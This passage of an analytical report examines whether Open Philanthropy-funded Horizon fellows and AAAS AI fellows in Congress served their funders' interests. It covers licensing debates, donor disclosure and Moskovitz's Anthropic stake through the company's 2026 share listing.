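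AAAS came up only when Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, and Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, defended Horizon by pointing to AAAS and TechCongress as other groups that fund technology fellows in Congress. Bordelon did not mention the new AI cohort, whose members were just starting in their Senate offices, or Horizon's $150,000 gift to it. Horizon made the gift that year, but possibly after the article came out.

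People have understandably confused the two groups. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices. A month later, each office also had an AAAS fellow, so "the AI fellow in Heinrich's office" could have meant either of two people. One man, Joseph Keller, had been through both organisations' programmes, first as an ordinary AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and later in Open Philanthropy's first class.

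Some of the coverage also simplified the story. Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's findings for Fortune four days later in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. She called the staffers "Open Philanthropy-funded fellows" and left out both Horizon and the replies to the critics. A reader who knew only her summary and then heard in December about six more AI fellows, partly funded by Horizon, could reasonably have taken them for the same people.

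### Did the fellows distract Congress from present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared her concern. He thought that Congress would take up AI only once before moving on, and that time spent on speculative risks would leave less for real ones.

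Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian's point was about Congress. Levine's reply was more relevant to the fellows. He said Open Philanthropy also funded many people in AI policy who did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

The first class partly supports him. Michael Yang worked on fairness in government technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that held a briefing for Congress on AI and civil rights in September 2023 to counterbalance Open Philanthropy's network. But Di Cooke and Hadrien Pouget came from research centres that study catastrophic risks, and a third of the class worked on biosecurity, another of Open Philanthropy's main worries. The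 class was less uniform than the network Raji described as "so homogenous", but it leaned towards its funder's interests.

There is little sign of this in the AAAS cohort. The bill Wagstaff helped write was about educating consumers, and the lessons Booth drew from her time on the Banking Committee were about consumer protection. Eoghan Stafford, the fellow in Wyden's office, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Cooke had also been a fellow, but that is weak evidence of what anyone did in the Senate.

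### Would licensing have helped the leading companies?

Raji also objected to the licensing plan Blumenthal had drawn up with Senator Josh Hawley. She argued that only a few companies could meet the licence requirements, so the plan would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine disagreed, writing that rules for the most powerful models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", while start-ups building less dangerous systems would be exempt.

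Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. Levine's argument works for a start-up that never builds a powerful model, which pays nothing under such a rule and gains a little on the leaders. Raji's works for a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI, which has to get a licence just as it becomes a serious rival and has less revenue to cover the cost. Raji's case probably matters more if the worry is about monopoly.

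The companies disagreed about licences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to require them, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners".

In the October article, the most direct lobbying for licensing came from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, rather than from a fellow. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month for research on AI risk, though RAND denied that its funders influenced its recommendations. Bordelon did not report that a Horizon fellow had promoted the plan, and in his December article he did not connect any of the AAAS fellows with licensing.

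### Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" through Horizon. Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, so his argument depended on its connections to two AI companies.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company.

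Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work rather than an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were motivated by profit. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic to make AI safer and promised that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

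These are good answers to an accusation of greed, but Stretton thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had an interest, whatever the funder's motives. Moskovitz's promise kept him from getting richer, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. Friendship and marriage can also affect judgment, even when no money is involved.

The AAAS cohort had a more direct conflict of this kind, because its donors included OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic was not among the five companies that donated. Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic could have affected the AAAS fellows only through a small and indirect contribution, unless an anonymous donor also had ties to Anthropic.

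### Did Horizon hide where the money came from?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its role. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that seemed independent, and he called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

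Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently, pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. In a fuller answer to the Chronicle of Philanthropy that November, he said Horizon had a written fundraising policy and would refuse money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. Under such a policy, Horizon would turn away a donor who asked for a licensing law but not one who just wanted more people in Washington thinking about AI risk, since that donor would not need to ask for anything specific.

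"Mask" was probably too strong a word, because Open Philanthropy had itself published the first fellows' names and hosts, and anyone who looked could find the connection. But someone who met a "Horizon fellow" in a Senate office in 2023 would have had no reason to check for ties to Open Philanthropy.

Both organisations also said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, Open Philanthropy praised ideological diversity and told candidates that they need not hold "any particular worldview". Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had the line about shared interests.

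The document does not contradict the denial outright, since a person can be interested in catastrophic risks and still think them exaggerated. But people who choose to study a danger are more likely than others to take it seriously, so a preference for shared interests would favor candidates who do, even if nobody asked about their beliefs. The document also dates from the fellowship's early days, and no evidence shows how much weight the selectors gave that line.

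AAAS chose its fellows separately, and its call for applicants specified the fields and experience it wanted. Skaggs's demand for disclosure still applies to AAAS, because most of the cohort's donors, other than the five companies, remain anonymous.

### What would show that a fellow changed a bill?

Good evidence that the fellow changed the bill would be a draft the fellow wrote, emails in which colleagues adopted the fellow's wording, or a senator's account of what would have been different without the fellow. Showing that a funder changed the bill would also require some sign that the funder had asked for the change, or that the fellow would have given different advice with a different funder.

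For the AAAS cohort, there is evidence of a fellow's influence but not of a funder's. By her own account, Wagstaff drafted the Consumers LEARN AI Act from an idea of her own. The evidence on Horizon's fellows is thinner. Bordelon wrote that they appeared to be taking "direct roles in writing AI bills", but he relied mainly on an Open Philanthropy web page about what fellows would do and on the photographs from the Senate forum. The offices told him little:

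| Host | What the office told Politico about its Horizon fellow |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan |
| Martin Heinrich | The fellow always works under senior staff, and the senator decides policy |
| Mike Rounds | Did not respond |
| Todd Young | The fellow specialises in biosecurity and has "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
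| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, then joined the permanent staff |

A later case had the same gap. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted the connection, but Banks's office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

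The Examiner had firmer evidence about the direction of two other fellows' work, because Horizon had published profiles of them. One had supported limits on chip exports at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. They worked on a policy that many of Horizon's backers favour, but neither profile identifies a bill that changed as a result.

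Comparing offices with and without fellows would not settle the matter either. Senators who already care about AI are the most likely to ask for an AI fellow, so their offices would probably produce more AI bills anyway.

### Scrutiny of Horizon since 2023

By 2025, criticism was also coming from the right. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, focused on Horizon's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics in 2023 had said that Horizon's fellows might help AI companies, but the Examiner worried about policies that could cost those companies money. While Banks's office had its Horizon fellow, it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Nvidia was one of the five companies that had paid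 for the first AAAS cohort, so the two programmes' funders did not necessarily want the same things from Congress.

Horizon told the Examiner that it took no policy positions and that host offices decided what fellows worked on. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who later became President Trump's science adviser, as a Horizon board member. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubted the movement's ideas, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

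Horizon also said that its "many donors" spanned the political spectrum, but this is hard to check. Tax filings collected by Grantable show that about $11.2 million of its 2024 gifts came through donor-advised funds. Granted AI, a grant-search service, puts Horizon's annual income at $13.3 million. If that figure is for 2024, about 84 percent of Horizon's income that year came from donors the public cannot identify. Skaggs's complaint about disclosure is therefore stronger now than when he made it, because Open Philanthropy was then known to be Horizon's main backer.

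In 2026 Trump administration officials also attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a senior Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The department has hosted Horizon fellows, according to a fellowship advertisement on a Rutgers jobs page. Horizon is still recruiting and plans to train its next class from January to March 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

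Demand for such fellows remains high because Congress has hired few specialists of its own. Irwin (2026) found in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to have a personal-office staffer working only on AI in October 2026. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by recruiting an AI fellow directly.

### What happened to Moskovitz's Anthropic shares?

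Moskovitz's promise became much more valuable on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, Levine told the New York Times in an article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). That stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

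The transfer is consistent with the promise and arguably goes further, since the couple gave up the shares as well as the returns. But it came more than a year after Politico's article, so while the first AAAS fellows were in the Senate, the only assurance was Moskovitz's promise.

Moskovitz has also distanced himself from Anthropic, telling the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that the company and its rivals should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider and bitter split between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that helped create it. Moskovitz's comments make the profit motive that Levine denied in 2023 look less plausible, since an investor who wanted only the highest return would be unlikely to call for a slowdown in the week of the share sale. The nonprofit still has its own stake in Anthropic's success,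 however.

More money from Anthropic may soon reach charities. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that many employees will be free to sell or donate most of theirs from next spring. If some of these donors pay for AI fellows in Congress, Stretton's objection will apply to them more directly than it did to Open Philanthropy, because they will have made their money by building the technology that Congress is trying to regulate.

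Levine would not name the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares, so outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any or whether it funds organisations that place fellows in government.
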